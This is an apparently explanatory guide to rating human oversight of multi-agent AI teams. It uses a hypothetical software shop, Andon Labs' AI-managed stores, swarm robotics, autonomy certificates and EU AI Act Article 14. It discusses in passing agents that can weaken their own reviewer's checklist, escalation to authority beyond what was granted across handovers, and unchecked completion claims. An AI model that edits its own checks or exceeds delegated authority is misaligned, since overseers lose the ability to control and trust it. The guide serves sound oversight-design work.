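In all four cases, the log would show a human vote on each of the 200 changes. A rater who counted every vote as an approval or refusal would report a human involvement rate of 100 percent. A better measure is the number of changes on which the agents split evenly, which the rater can count from the voting records without these formulas.

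Suppose a change still needs three votes, but one of them must be the programmer's. This veto lets the programmer block any change, and the programmer decides the result whenever at least two agents approve. That happens in 11 of the 16 combinations of agent votes, and 99.6 percent of the time if each agent independently approves 90 percent of changes. The veto matters most when the agents nearly always approve, which is when an ordinary vote from the programmer hardly matters.

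However, a veto doesn't let the programmer start anything. If the programmer wants to repair the refund system and three agents vote against it, the repair doesn't happen. The rater should record the power to block and the power to start separately, because a person who can only block can keep the team from doing harm but can't make it do anything useful.

### One person and a swarm

An ordinary vote also gives the human less power as the team grows. If 100 agents vote independently and each is equally likely to vote for or against a change, the human's vote would break a tie on only about 8 percent of changes. It also isn't practical for the human to review each agent's work in a team that large. Swarm robotics researchers faced this problem before large teams of AI agents were common.

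Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, consider how people could control groups of military robots. At the time, developers had mainly shown that swarms could do narrow tasks such as flying in formation or searching an area. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli divide the problem into three parts:

- *Command* is the orders people give, such as which area to search.
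- *Control* is the set of algorithms that distribute tasks within the swarm.
- *Coordination* is how the robots carry out those tasks together, for example by following a leader or voting among themselves.

In the shop, the owner's Monday goals are command, the planner's rules for assigning tasks are control, and the exchanges between the coders and the reviewer are coordination. People may design all three, but only command requires a person while the team is running.

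Ekelhof and Persi Paoli argue that directing each robot in a swarm is impossible and counterproductive, so human involvement has to shift to the swarm as a whole. They accept that interaction between machines may leave humans without control in some circumstances, but don't think this is inevitable. OpenAI's researchers had control over the whole group of agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Someone who can halt 100 agents with one order has more control than someone who only has one vote alongside theirs.

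But giving an order doesn't guarantee the intended result. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for explaining how the rules that individual robots follow relate to the behaviour of the group, so a person who knows every rule may still be unable to predict what the swarm will do. The rater should test an order. For example, the owner could order a large team to stop all releases, and the rater could record how many agents comply and how long the last one takes. Ghanem also recommends halt drills. The halt has to work before the harm occurs. If it takes ten minutes and a faulty refund program can empty the account in two, the owner can't prevent that loss.

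The route an order takes also affects how much control a human has. A person may command one robot that acts as a central controller, several squad leaders or the whole swarm. The shop's owner gives the goals to the planner, so the owner's control depends on the planner passing them on accurately. A halt order should go directly to every agent, or to the software that runs them, so that one faulty agent can't block it.

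### When agents direct human workers

At Andon Market, a real shop in San Francisco, an AI agent gives people instructions. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna, built on Anthropic's Claude, chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours. Lichtenberg describes the company's businesses as teams in which a lead agent has sub-agents for procurement, customer messages and logistics. People work at the shop too, so it is a mixed team.

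Luna also chose the staff. Leib (2026) reports in *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* that Luna advertised the jobs, invited 20 candidates to phone interviews and made several offers. The founders say they only watched, even when Luna rejected applicants who understood AI well and whom they thought suitable.

*Andon Labs*, the company's profile on the website of Y Combinator, one of its backers, describes its work as "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". The shop has humans in it, so the description makes sense only if "humans" means people who make decisions, which is how co-founder Lukas Petersson explains it in Lichtenberg's article.

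One incident shows how little authority the workers had. In June, two doctors tried to buy something in the shop while Luna was offline. The employee on duty couldn't take cash, a card or an online payment because nobody had authorised them to, and the purchase took about two weeks of emails. The employee was essential to running the shop but couldn't complete a sale without the agent.

To see how a rater could go wrong, suppose that in one day Luna makes 40 decisions about orders, prices and schedules, and someone at Andon Labs changes one of them. The workers complete 160 tasks on Luna's instructions, such as unpacking boxes and arranging shelves. These numbers are invented, but the problem would arise in any shop with a similar division of labour.

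| What the rater counts | Calculation | Apparent human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Every human act | 161 of 200 decisions and tasks | 80.5% |
| Human approvals, changes and stops | 1 of 40 decisions | 2.5% |

The first figure makes the shop look like L2, where a user and an agent share the work. The second is closer to L4, where the agent turns to a person only occasionally. If Luna hired ten more people to unpack boxes, the first figure would rise even though nobody had gained any say over the agent's decisions. Counting every human act as oversight therefore underrates the shop's autonomy, and the error grows with the number of people the agent directs.

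A real rating would need records of who made each decision, which are harder to get. Luna writes in *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's website, that it makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. It says, for example, that no human first approved its orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards or its changes to employees' schedules. Luna takes broken tools and strategic questions to a "Board", presumably people at Andon Labs. An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, so a rater should check it against purchase records and find out whether larger orders need approval.

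The same post claims that Luna can "technically" fire staff. When the shop first dismissed someone, in August 2026, people were involved at several points. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) presents the dismissal as an early glimpse of what an AI boss could be like. The Next Web gives a more complicated account, in which the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had issued warnings and arranged extra training, but it had lost track of the attendance policy it wrote months earlier. Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation.

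Andon Labs' involvement counts as human oversight under all three rules, provided the rater places the company outside the boundary. The Next Web goes further, claiming that every consequential decision so far has followed a human prompt. That is hard to reconcile with the hiring unless the original instruction to open a shop counts as the prompt, and by that standard almost any agent's decisions would follow a human prompt.

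A decision map for the shop would include these rows:

| Decision | Who decides | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the lease | The founders | Make the decision |
| Choosing stock, prices and staff hours | Luna | Carry out the instructions |
| Hiring | Luna | The founders watch, and Andon Labs becomes the employer |
| Dismissing a worker | Andon Labs, on Luna's recommendation | Prompt the recommendation, review it and carry it out |

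The workers have some protection from penalties. Luna writes the rules and issues warnings, but Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the workers' pay. In its launch post, which Lichtenberg quotes, the company promises that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone". This makes it safer for a worker to object to one of Luna's orders, but the worker still has no authority to cancel the order, so the objection isn't binding review.

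### Resistance from inside

Someone could object that this approach underestimates the workers. The outsider rule leaves out every human member, and even the human-only rule gives no credit to people who only carry out instructions. Yet workers can argue, stall, refuse or leave, and an agent without a body depends on them.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm gives the objection some support. Willison (2026) quotes the company's account of how Mona, the agent in charge, ordered 120 eggs for a café that had no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas eventually displayed its strange purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

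An agent may also have less control over its staff than its formal authority suggests. In Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI*, an employee at Andon Market describes the work as the easiest job he has ever had and his AI supervisor as "a damn near non-entity". The supervisor tolerated months of lateness, so it didn't have much control over when people arrived.

These are good reasons to record what human members can do, but not to count everything they do as oversight. The rater can record their powers one decision at a time. At the café, the record might look like this:

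| Decision | What the baristas could do | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the eggs | Object after the order | No power to stop the purchase |
| Putting the eggs in the oven | Refuse, if nobody else would do it | A human stop, which counts under the human-only rule |
| Choosing the next order | Complain or display the mistakes | Advice, unless Mona must follow it |
| Keeping the café open | Walk out together | Power to halt physical work, at some cost to themselves |

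The last power is considerable, because neither shop could serve customers for long without staff. But workers can't use a walkout to block one bad order while the rest of the business continues, and they may lose wages or their jobs. A person with an ordinary veto could refuse the eggs and keep working.

A map drawn from the design alone will still miss informal powers, since a developer is unlikely to record in an agent's settings that the baristas may ignore its instructions. The rater should therefore interview the workers and compare the agents' instructions with what people actually did. If workers didn't carry out six of 100 instructions, they may have forgotten four and refused two that they thought were wrong. Only the refusals are oversight, and only if they stopped the action. The worker who was late for 17 shifts disrupted Luna's schedule, but the lateness wasn't a judgement on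 any of Luna's decisions.

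## Turn the findings into a rating

A rater can publish the findings as one level for the whole collective, as separate results for internal and external oversight, or as a profile with an entry for each kind of decision. The shorter forms are easier to compare but leave more out. Rating the shop team in full shows how much they leave out.

### The shop team's week

Suppose the team's coders now propose 1,000 changes a week. The reviewer approves 900 straight away and returns 100. The coders fix 95 of these, and the reviewer approves the new versions. The agents can't agree on the other five, so they escalate them to the owner, who approves three and refuses two.

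releases = 900 + 95 + 3 = 998

human involvement rate = 5 ÷ 1,000 proposed changes = 0.5%

Suppose also that 50 of the 1,000 changes were faulty when the coders proposed them. The reviewer returned 40 of the 50, and the coders repaired those without adding new faults. None of the five escalated changes was faulty, so the other ten were among the 900 changes that the reviewer approved immediately.

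catch rate = 40 ÷ 50 = 80%

faults released = 50 − 40 = 10

The reviewer therefore also returned 60 (6.3 percent) of the 950 changes that had nothing wrong with them. Five of those 60 took up the owner's time. The two that the owner refused would have worked, but they weren't what the owner wanted.

In a real week the rater would have to estimate the catch rate, and with only 50 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67 to 89 percent.

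The rater should also check that the 95 later approvals cover the versions customers received. In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar (2026) studied 45 sessions in which one developer worked with coding agents. They estimate that 23.4 percent of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended with no independent check after the last edit. If a coder in the shop could keep editing after the reviewer approved a change, the log would show an approval for code the reviewer never saw.

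When only human oversight counts, the team is L4 for releases, because it does the work itself and asks the owner only for approval. To see what this level depends on, a rater can remove the reviewer and the escalations one at a time. We assume that without the reviewer, the coders would still escalate the same five changes. If the reviewer stays but the coders can't escalate, the reviewer's refusal is final, so those five changes are never released.

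| Version of the team | Releases | Human involvement rate | Faults released | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer and escalation | 998 | 0.5% | 10 | L4 |
| Escalation only | 998 | 0.5% | 50 | L4 |
| Reviewer only | 995 | 0% | 10 | L5 |
| Neither | 1,000 | 0% | 50 | L5 |

Without the reviewer, the team releases five times as many faults, but its level and human involvement rate stay the same. Removing escalation raises the level to L5 and does not increase the number of faults released. A customer choosing between the L4 team without a reviewer and the L5 team with one should probably choose the L5 team.

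The owner might not agree. Without escalation, three changes the owner wanted would never go out. Without escalation or a reviewer, two changes the owner didn't want would reach customers. The level records this loss of control, which the fault counts leave out.

### One level for the whole team

The case for a single level is that people can remember it and sort products by it. The working group behind ALFUS, the US government framework for robots, debated this at its first workshop. According to NIST's *Meeting Report for the First Federal Agencies Ad Hoc Working Group Meeting* (2003), some participants preferred named modes of operation because a numbered scale implies equal steps. Others replied that soldiers relate better to numbers. The group favoured a simple scale of 1 to 10 for commanders and other users, with a detailed specification behind it for engineers and evaluators.

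A measure can be so general that it stops being useful. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory scored robots on how well they could move, acquire energy and protect themselves. According to *A Briefing on Metrics and Risks for Autonomous Decision-Making in Aerospace Applications* (Frost, Goebel and Celaya, 2012), US Air Force researchers used these three measures to place an ant, a toaster and a human on the same chart, but found the measures inadequate for rating uncrewed aircraft.

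L1 to L5 are more specific than that, but a single level still covers very different teams. The two L4 teams in the table release 10 and 50 faults. A team whose owner approves all 1,000 releases can also be L4, because a person who approves finished work is an approver however often they do it. The human involvement rate at L4 could therefore range from near zero to 100 percent of releases, so it should always appear beside the level.

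Two levels are comparable only if both raters counted the same people's oversight, drew the boundary in the same way and rated similar decisions. A rating such as "L4 with respect to its human owner, for releasing changes" gives a buyer a better chance of comparing two shops than "L4" alone.

A rater also can't get the team's level by averaging its members' levels. In an example from the ALFUS workshop, a team of robotic vehicles patrols a site, and each vehicle can have its own levels for movement, surveillance and communication. When several vehicles act as a unit, NIST recommends rating the unit on what it does together, such as travelling in convoy. A rater should likewise rate the shop team on what it does together rather than average its coders' levels.

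### A pair for internal and external oversight

A pair keeps the level for external oversight and adds a separate entry for what the agents do to check one another. This is enough to tell the four versions of the shop apart:

| Version of the team | External oversight | Internal oversight of releases |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer and escalation | L4 | Binding on every change; catches 80% of faults |
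| Escalation only | L4 | None |
| Reviewer only | L5 | Binding on every change; catches 80% of faults |
| Neither | L5 | None |

For the internal half of the rating, plain words are safer than L1 to L5. Those levels describe the role of the user who made the request, and a reviewer usually isn't the user. A result such as "L4 outside, L1 inside" would also tempt people to average the two numbers and conclude that the team is moderately supervised. The description should include whether internal review is absent, advisory or binding, which actions it covers, and its catch rate.

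Space engineers have a similar problem, and *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) proposes six levels for spacecraft, from 0 to 5. At Level 0, the ground station determines everything the craft does, except for an automatic switch to a safe mode when something goes wrong. The paper also proposes six parallel levels for the ground station's software, which compare that software with its human operators.

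Suppose a Level 0 satellite takes its orders from a Level 4 ground system, which makes and carries out mission plans and then reports to people. A reader who knew only the satellite's level would think that people controlled it closely, while one who knew only the ground system's level wouldn't know how little the satellite decides for itself. Giving both levels, and naming the overseer for each, makes the arrangement clear.

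A pair covers only one kind of decision. The shop's pair covers releases, so a buyer couldn't learn from it that a coder can propose weakening the reviewer's checklist, or that the planner rents servers without asking.

### A profile by kind of decision

*Autonomous Cooperative Levels of Multiple-Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) offers a profile for groups. It lists five things that people do when they share out work: dividing a mission into tasks (A), checking who can do what (B), allocating the tasks (C), ordering them (D) and reallocating any that are new or left over (E). Each function scores 1 if a human controls it, 2 if the machines act while a human monitors them, and 3 if no human is involved.

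In their example, a pilot divides up the mission and checks which vehicles suit which tasks. The vehicles then share out the tasks by auction and decide their order. If new tasks come up, the vehicles take them on while the pilot monitors. The resulting rating, A1-B1-C3-D3-E2, shows where the human is involved, which a single number in the middle of a scale would not.

The drawback of profiles is that most pairs can't be ranked without deciding which functions matter most. One system is clearly more autonomous than another only if it scores at least as high on all five functions and higher on at least one. There are 243 possible profiles, and of the 29,403 pairs of different profiles, only 7,533, or 26 percent, meet this condition.

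A profile can also omit the decision a reader cares about. The shop's planner divides, allocates and orders the work without a person, so the team's profile on this scheme would be A3-B3-C3-D3-E3. The profile would be the same if the owner approved every release, because none of the five letters covers approval of finished work. The rater therefore has to choose rows that suit the collective, and these are already in the decision map.

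The profile below is for the shop's busy week. We assume that the owner set two goals, each change began as one task, and the other activity was roughly normal for a week of this size. Feng, McDonald and Zhang designed their levels for whole agents, so using them row by row is an adaptation.

| Decision | A human decides before the effect | Review by another agent | Level when only humans count |
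|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the week's goals | 2 of 2 | None | Not delegated |
| Planning and assigning tasks | 0 of 1,000 | None | L5 |
| Editing the test copy of the shop | 0 of 30,000 | None | L5 |
| Releasing changes | 5 of 1,000 | Binding on all 1,000, unless the owner overrules it | L4 |
| Renting test servers | 0 of 5 | None | L5 |
| Editing the reviewer's checklist | 0 of 1 | Binding, unless the owner overrules it | L4 |
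| Changing agents' permissions | 1 of 1 | None | Not delegated |
| Shutting down | Did not arise; only the owner can | None | Not delegated |

The owner's weekly goals should have their own row because they determine what the other 32,000 or so decisions are for. But they shouldn't lower the level for releases, because an owner can ask for a faster checkout page without seeing the code that handles customers' cards.

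Other scales give goals more weight. At the top level of Baker and Phillips' scale, a spacecraft develops its own mission parameters. The version of the shop team without escalation still doesn't choose its own goals, so it would probably reach only Level 4 there, although it is L5 on the scale used here. A rater can't convert a number from one scale to another just because both end at 5.

The rows also have to describe the team's total activity. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) warn that a group of agents can fail even when every control on the individual agents works. They suggest limiting the group's combined spending with a supplier. If ten agents may each spend $500 without approval, the profile should record that the team may spend $5,000.

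Many readers will want to turn the profile back into one level, and the result depends on how they do it. For the five decisions that the owner has delegated:

- taking the highest level in any row gives L5;
- averaging the rows gives 4.6, which rounds to L5;
- choosing the row for releases gives L4.

The average is the hardest of these to defend. The step from L4 to L5 may be much larger than the step from L3 to L4, so an "L4.6" has no clear meaning. The average would also change if the rater split one row into two. Taking the highest level is cautious, but here that level comes from the agents' permission to edit a private test copy, which is no reason for alarm. It is better to give the level for the decision that matters most to the reader and name that decision beside it.

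### Scales that rank groups higher

Being a group doesn't raise a system's level on the L1 to L5 scale, but it does on some other scales. The best known of these is Bruce Clough's Autonomous Control Levels (2002), which he developed for uncrewed aircraft at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Frost and colleagues describe 11 levels, from a remotely piloted aircraft at 0 to a completely autonomous one at 10. The scale rates how an aircraft observes, orients itself, decides and acts. According to Baker and Phillips, the levels up to 4 or 5 concern a single aircraft, and the higher levels concern groups. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (2020) numbers the levels slightly differently but also puts cooperation between aircraft near the top. It says an aircraft reaches each level by adding functions to those of the level below.

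Such a scale is useful for planning research, since getting aircraft to cooperate is harder than getting one to follow a route. But it doesn't measure how closely anyone supervises them. Compare two imaginary systems:

| System | What people do | Place on a scale that ranks groups higher | L1 to L5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four drones that can coordinate a search | An operator plans the flight and approves every manoeuvre | Upper half | L1 |
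| One drone that inspects a pipeline | An operator sends it out and can only watch or shut it down | Lower half | L5 |

The two scales rank the drones in opposite orders. The actual Air Force chart has further requirements, and the closely supervised group might fail some of them. But if a scale assigns a high level for the ability to coordinate, it can't also assign a low level for close supervision.

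Baker and Phillips object to the ranking for a different reason. It implies that every craft must be highly autonomous by itself before it can join a group, which they call "overly restrictive". A cluster of satellites may include some with important but simple jobs. The shop's coders likewise can't release anything without permission, yet they belong to an L4 team. Baker and Phillips instead use the same six levels for a single satellite and for a swarm. In both cases they compare what the craft decide with what a human operator on the ground decides, so adding a satellite doesn't by itself change the level.

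Clough's work on swarms also makes it hard to infer much about the members from the group. *UAV Swarming* (Clough, 2002) informally defines swarming as getting many small, cheap, "dumb" things to do the job of one expensive, smart thing. Each member follows simple rules and reacts to what is near it, and the group's behaviour emerges from their interactions. A team, by contrast, has a plan and specialised roles, and losing one member can cripple it. Clough's rule of thumb from nature is "Stupid Things Swarm, Smart Things Team". The shop's agents are a team by this definition, because the other four could not release anything if the reviewer failed.

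We should expect larger groups to get less human review of each action. Clough notes that if a swarm had to ask before every lethal action, its requests might overwhelm the operators. The shop's owner would face a milder version of this problem, since reading all 1,000 changes at five minutes each would take 83 hours a week. But the owner could still insist on reading the 200 or so changes that affect payments, or hire people to read the rest. A rater therefore has to find out which changes people actually review, rather than infer it from the number of agents.

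Khan and Kumar also give multi-agent work its own place on their scale for coding agents. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and its labels overlap confusingly with L1 to L5.

| Soei level | What the agents may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Suggest | Propose code | Apply every change |
| 1: Assisted edit | Edit files | Approve steps |
| 2: Verified edit | Edit and return work without approval of each step | Review work that is unverified or in dispute |
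| 3: Multi-agent autonomy | Run agents that build on each other's work | Audit a sample |
| 4: Unattended delivery | Merge and deploy within a policy | Set the policy and review audits |

The two right-hand columns can give different levels for the same system. If a developer runs six agents that build on each other's work but approves every step, the agents' work fits level 3 and the developer's role fits level 1. A single agent that releases software by itself would be at level 4 even if it had never worked in a group. The shop team also releases its own software, so it fits level 4 best, and most of what makes it a collective doesn't affect that rating.

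The scale is more useful as a set of conditions for granting permission. Before agents may work at level 3, Khan and Kumar want a record of exactly which version of each file passed between them. They also want independent checks behind at least 95 percent of the agents' claims to have finished something. In their own 45 sessions, 42.2 percent of tasks completed after an edit had such a check. That figure includes any checks the code failed, because their prototype detects only whether a check ran. Agents that later fall below the standard lose the level automatically.

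There is good reason to ask for more evidence when agents pass work to one another. In the same sessions, a method that looked for handovers within ten minutes of each other found only 6 of the 24 pairs of sessions in which one had reused another's work. Darapaneni and colleagues add a simple model of what can go wrong. Suppose that at each handover there is an 8 percent chance that an agent requests more authority than the sender had, and that nothing blocks the request. The chance that the final action exceeds the original authority is then:

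1 − (1 − 0.08)ᵏ, where *k* is the number of handovers

If each handover has an 8 percent chance of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 22 percent after three handovers and 49 percent after eight. The 8 percent is only an illustration, but the risk grows with the number of handovers, so that number belongs in a description of risk. It should not affect the autonomy level, because a chain of eight handovers may or may not end with a person checking the final action.

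Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, avoid mixing the two by treating autonomy as one of four dimensions of an "agentic profile", alongside efficacy, goal complexity and generality. A group that can pursue more complicated goals than its members could alone can then score higher on goal complexity while its autonomy stays the same. Several other writers also prefer separate dimensions. War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* separates how people control a machine from how complex it is and which decisions it makes. Bornstein (2015), in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, repeats advice that the US Defense Department should adopt a framework with three facets.

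An agentic profile describes the whole system from four angles, but unlike the profile by decision, it doesn't list who controls each choice. It would help someone compare the shop team with a chess program, but wouldn't by itself show that another agent approves the shop's releases. To rate the autonomy dimension, the rater also has to decide where the system's boundary is. Lassiter and Bent, who treat autonomy as one of five dimensions, define it as the capacity to operate without external guidance. What counts as external depends on whether the rater is assessing one coder or the whole team.

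A rater who isn't sure what a scale measures can imagine human control changing while the group stays the same. If the shop's owner started planning the work and approving every step, the team would still have five agents and would coordinate as well as before. If the team's rating wouldn't fall, the scale isn't measuring human oversight.

### Which form to use

The best form depends on what the reader has to decide.

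| What the reader needs to do | Best form | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sort many products, or set a simple rule for a whole company | One level, with the overseer and decision named | Anyone can apply it quickly |
| Choose between two designs for the same job | A pair, with the catch rate | It separates a team with a good reviewer from one without |
| Run a collective, change it or investigate a failure | A profile | It shows who controlled the decision in question |

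These forms don't compete, because a rater who has completed the profile can produce the other two from it in a few minutes. The reverse isn't possible. It therefore makes sense to publish the short result first and the profile behind it, much as the ALFUS group planned to do for commanders and engineers. For the shop, the short result could read:

> The collective has an L4 rating with respect to the human owner for releasing changes to the live shop. The owner decided 5 of 1,000 proposed changes. Another agent must approve every change unless the owner overrules that agent. The reviewing agent caught 40 of 50 known faults.

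The statement should also have a date, since one edit to the approval rules could make it wrong. If there is room for another sentence, the best addition is probably that agents can change the reviewer's checklist without a human. A buyer might otherwise assume the reviewer will stay as strict as it was in the test.

### Common mistakes

Most rating mistakes have a recognisable sign, often a level that changes when it shouldn't or doesn't change when it should.

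| Mistake | Sign |
|---|---|
| Counting agents' approvals as human oversight | The level falls when the owner adds another AI reviewer |
| Combining the members' levels into a level for the team | The level changes when the planner splits the same work among more coders |
| Raising the level because the system is a group | The level stays the same when a person starts planning the work and approving every step |
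| Treating the level as a safety score | Someone expects every L5 team to release more faults than every L4 team |
| Moving the boundary partway through | The reviewer is a member in one table and an outsider in another |
| Letting harmless actions dominate the count | The human involvement rate falls when the software starts logging smaller steps |
| Giving credit for approvals that nobody had time to consider | The approvals would take more hours to read than the reviewer worked |
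| Counting human labour as oversight | The level falls when the shop hires another packer |
| Accepting an approval of an earlier version | The last edit is later than the approval |
| Rating one week instead of the design | The level changes from week to week although the approval rules don't |

The last mistake is easy to make with a collective that seldom needs help. If the shop's agents agreed about everything one week, the owner would decide none of the 1,000 changes, and the week's figures would match an L5 team's. The team would still be L4, because under its rules the next dispute would still go to the owner. A rater who sees no escalations should test the escalation route, since a broken route would also produce zero escalations.

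## Use the rating in certificates and law

A certifier could use a rating to decide how much freedom to allow a collective, a company to choose its controls, and a lawyer to check whether people have as much control over it as the law requires. These uses need different forms of the rating.

| Decision | Form of rating it needs | What else matters |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to certify a collective | A maximum level for a named decision, with the members and rules listed | Whether the collective stays within that level when tested |
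| Which internal controls to apply | One level | What the agents can reach and damage |
| Whether human oversight is adequate under EU law | A profile | Whether the overseers can understand, overrule and stop the system |
| Whether EU law treats the system as high-risk | None | What the system is for |

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose an *autonomy certificate*, a digital document that sets the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. It covers one technical specification (the model, prompts and tools) and one operating environment. An outside body, such as a government agency, nonprofit or company, would issue it.

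The developer gives this body a working copy of the agent and an *autonomy case*, which provides evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The autonomy case is modeled on the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The certifier then runs its own private tests and either issues the certificate or asks for a better agent or a better case. When a change makes the certificate lapse, the developer submits an updated agent and case.

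Other developers and other agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata. Feng and colleagues expect this to help developers choose agents that work well together and test the right parts of each one. An L4 or L5 agent needs close testing of its long-term planning, while for an L2 or L3 agent, testing how it decides when to consult the user is more important.

They also warn against treating a lower level as proof of lower risk. Suppose an L5 agent can earn money by itself, while an L4 agent can do so only if its user approves one step. A company that tests only whether agents succeed alone would consider the L4 agent much safer, although it could be just as risky with that approval.

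The hardest claim to prove is that the agent goes "no higher" than its maximum level. An assisted evaluation measures how little help an agent needs, but a maximum level is a promise that the agent will ask when it should, so the certifier has to try to make it act without asking. For the shop team, this means checking that disputed changes always reach the owner. If 299 typical disputes all do, the certifier can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 100 would fail to. At five escalations a week, that many disputes would take more than a year to arise, so the certifier would have to stage most of them.

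### A certificate for a whole collective

The shop team could hold a certificate of its own, but a specification that listed only models, prompts and tools would leave out the arrangements that make the team L4. Its certificate would also need entries like these:

| Item | Possible entry for the shop | Risk if the certificate omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer and decision | L4 with respect to the human owner, for releases | An AI could replace the owner without changing the level |
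| Members | The five named agents and at most ten helpers | The team could add agents that nobody tested |
| Reviewer's rules | A named model and checklist; refusals are binding; only the owner can edit the checklist | The agents could weaken their own review |
| Escalation rules | Unresolved disputes go to the owner, and the change waits for an answer | The team could treat silence as approval |
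| Shutdown | The owner's halt order reaches every agent and helper | Helpers could keep working after the team stops |

The shop doesn't yet meet the entry for the reviewer's rules, because its agents can edit the checklist without the owner. A certifier could require the owner to fix this or could record the weaker rule, but shouldn't leave it out.

Separate certificates for the five agents wouldn't replace the team's certificate. Each coder is L1 because the planner directs it. If the owner removed the escalation rule from the software that routes disputes, the team would move from L4 to L5, but the coders' L1 certificates would remain valid because their models, prompts, tools and user would be the same. A customer who read only those certificates might also assume that a person directs the coders, although the scale allows the user to be an AI, as the planner is here.

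The team needs its own tests too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, recommends testing the assembled system over many rounds in a controlled environment, starting with few agents and few permitted actions. Testers should also cause faults, for example by delaying a reply or making an agent unavailable. A certifier could switch off the shop's reviewer during a release and see whether the team holds the release. Certificates for individual agents would still help the owner replace a coder, but they can't show how the team handles a missing reviewer.

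### Risk tiers inside a company

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* uses levels L1 to L5 to help sort a company's agents into three risk tiers. An assessor chooses an agent's level and scores the agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions, such as data sensitivity, reversibility and control over other agents.

| Tier | Scores | Effect of the autonomy level | Examples of controls |
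|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Every dimension scores 1 | L1 and L2 correspond to low risk | Documentation, audit logs |
| Medium | The highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5 | L3 or L4 raises a borderline case to this tier | Kill switch, enhanced monitoring |
| High | Any dimension scores 3 | L5 is enough by itself | Third-party validation, regulatory reporting |

The autonomy level affects the tier less than the table suggests. If every dimension scores 1, the average is also 1, and a single 2 puts the agent in the medium tier. Taken literally, the rules therefore leave no borderline between low and medium, and L3 and L4 never change the result. L5 can change it only if no dimension scores 3. But autonomy is one of the twelve dimensions, and it scores 3 for fully autonomous operation without real-time oversight, so most L5 agents would be in the high tier anyway.

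A scheme that measures risk can reasonably rate a less autonomous system as riskier than a more autonomous one. In ARC's illustrative examples, a decision-support system at L1 to L2 is high-risk because it may handle regulated data, while an L3 agent that handles transactions is medium-risk. A company that wants to know how involved people are should record the autonomy level separately rather than infer it from the risk tier.

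ARC gives a multi-agent system the highest tier of any of its agents. This prevents several harmless agents from lowering the rating of a system that contains a dangerous one, but it can miss risks that come from agents acting together. For example, two agents that could each harm one department would both score 2 for the scale of possible harm, even if together they could harm the whole company, which would score 3. Until ARC includes its planned fuller treatment of multi-agent systems, it would be safer to score the collective as a unit as well and use the higher result.

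Adding an AI reviewer can also raise the tier. An agent that supervises others scores 2 for control over other agents, so a team that previously scored 1 on everything would move from low to medium. This is partly reasonable, because a faulty reviewer can affect all the work it checks. But ARC's twelve dimensions don't directly account for a reviewer's catch rate, so a company should report that separately too.

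### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems. These include certain products that already need an independent safety assessment, and systems intended for uses that the Act lists in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. The list includes selecting job applicants but not maintaining a shop's software.

Suppose a recruitment collective handles 1,000 applications. One agent scores them and another reviews the scores. The agents reject 900 applicants and shortlist 95, and a human recruiter decides the five cases where the agents disagree. For rejecting applicants, the collective is L4 with respect to the recruiter.

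A lower autonomy level wouldn't take this system out of the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement doesn't change. A developer can use the degree of human involvement to help show that a system does only narrow or preparatory work, which may qualify for an exemption, but adding a human approval step isn't enough by itself.

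The draft also treats linked agents as one system when their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, so the developer couldn't avoid the rules by presenting the scoring agent and the reviewer as separate products. The European Commission notes that the guidelines aren't binding, and it hasn't yet issued guidance on how to meet the oversight requirement itself. The Act has no separate category for agents. The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that the ordinary rules apply to them, but describes the Commission's thinking on agents as preliminary.

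Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, "natural persons" (human beings) must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The *provider*, usually the developer, must supply the system in a form that lets the overseers do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table compares these five things with what a reviewing agent could contribute.

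| What the overseers must be able to do | How a reviewing agent could help | What the recruiter would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it | Report unusual patterns in the scores | Enough knowledge to judge the reports |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Plant test errors | Independent judgement, including about the reviewer |
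| Interpret its output correctly | Explain a score | Access to the application, to check the explanation |
| Decide not to use its output, or override or reverse it | Refuse a doubtful score | Power to overrule both agents |
| Intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop | Raise an alarm or start a halt | A stop control that doesn't depend on the agents |

A reviewing agent could help the recruiter with all five abilities, but its work alone would not satisfy the article, which requires that people have them.

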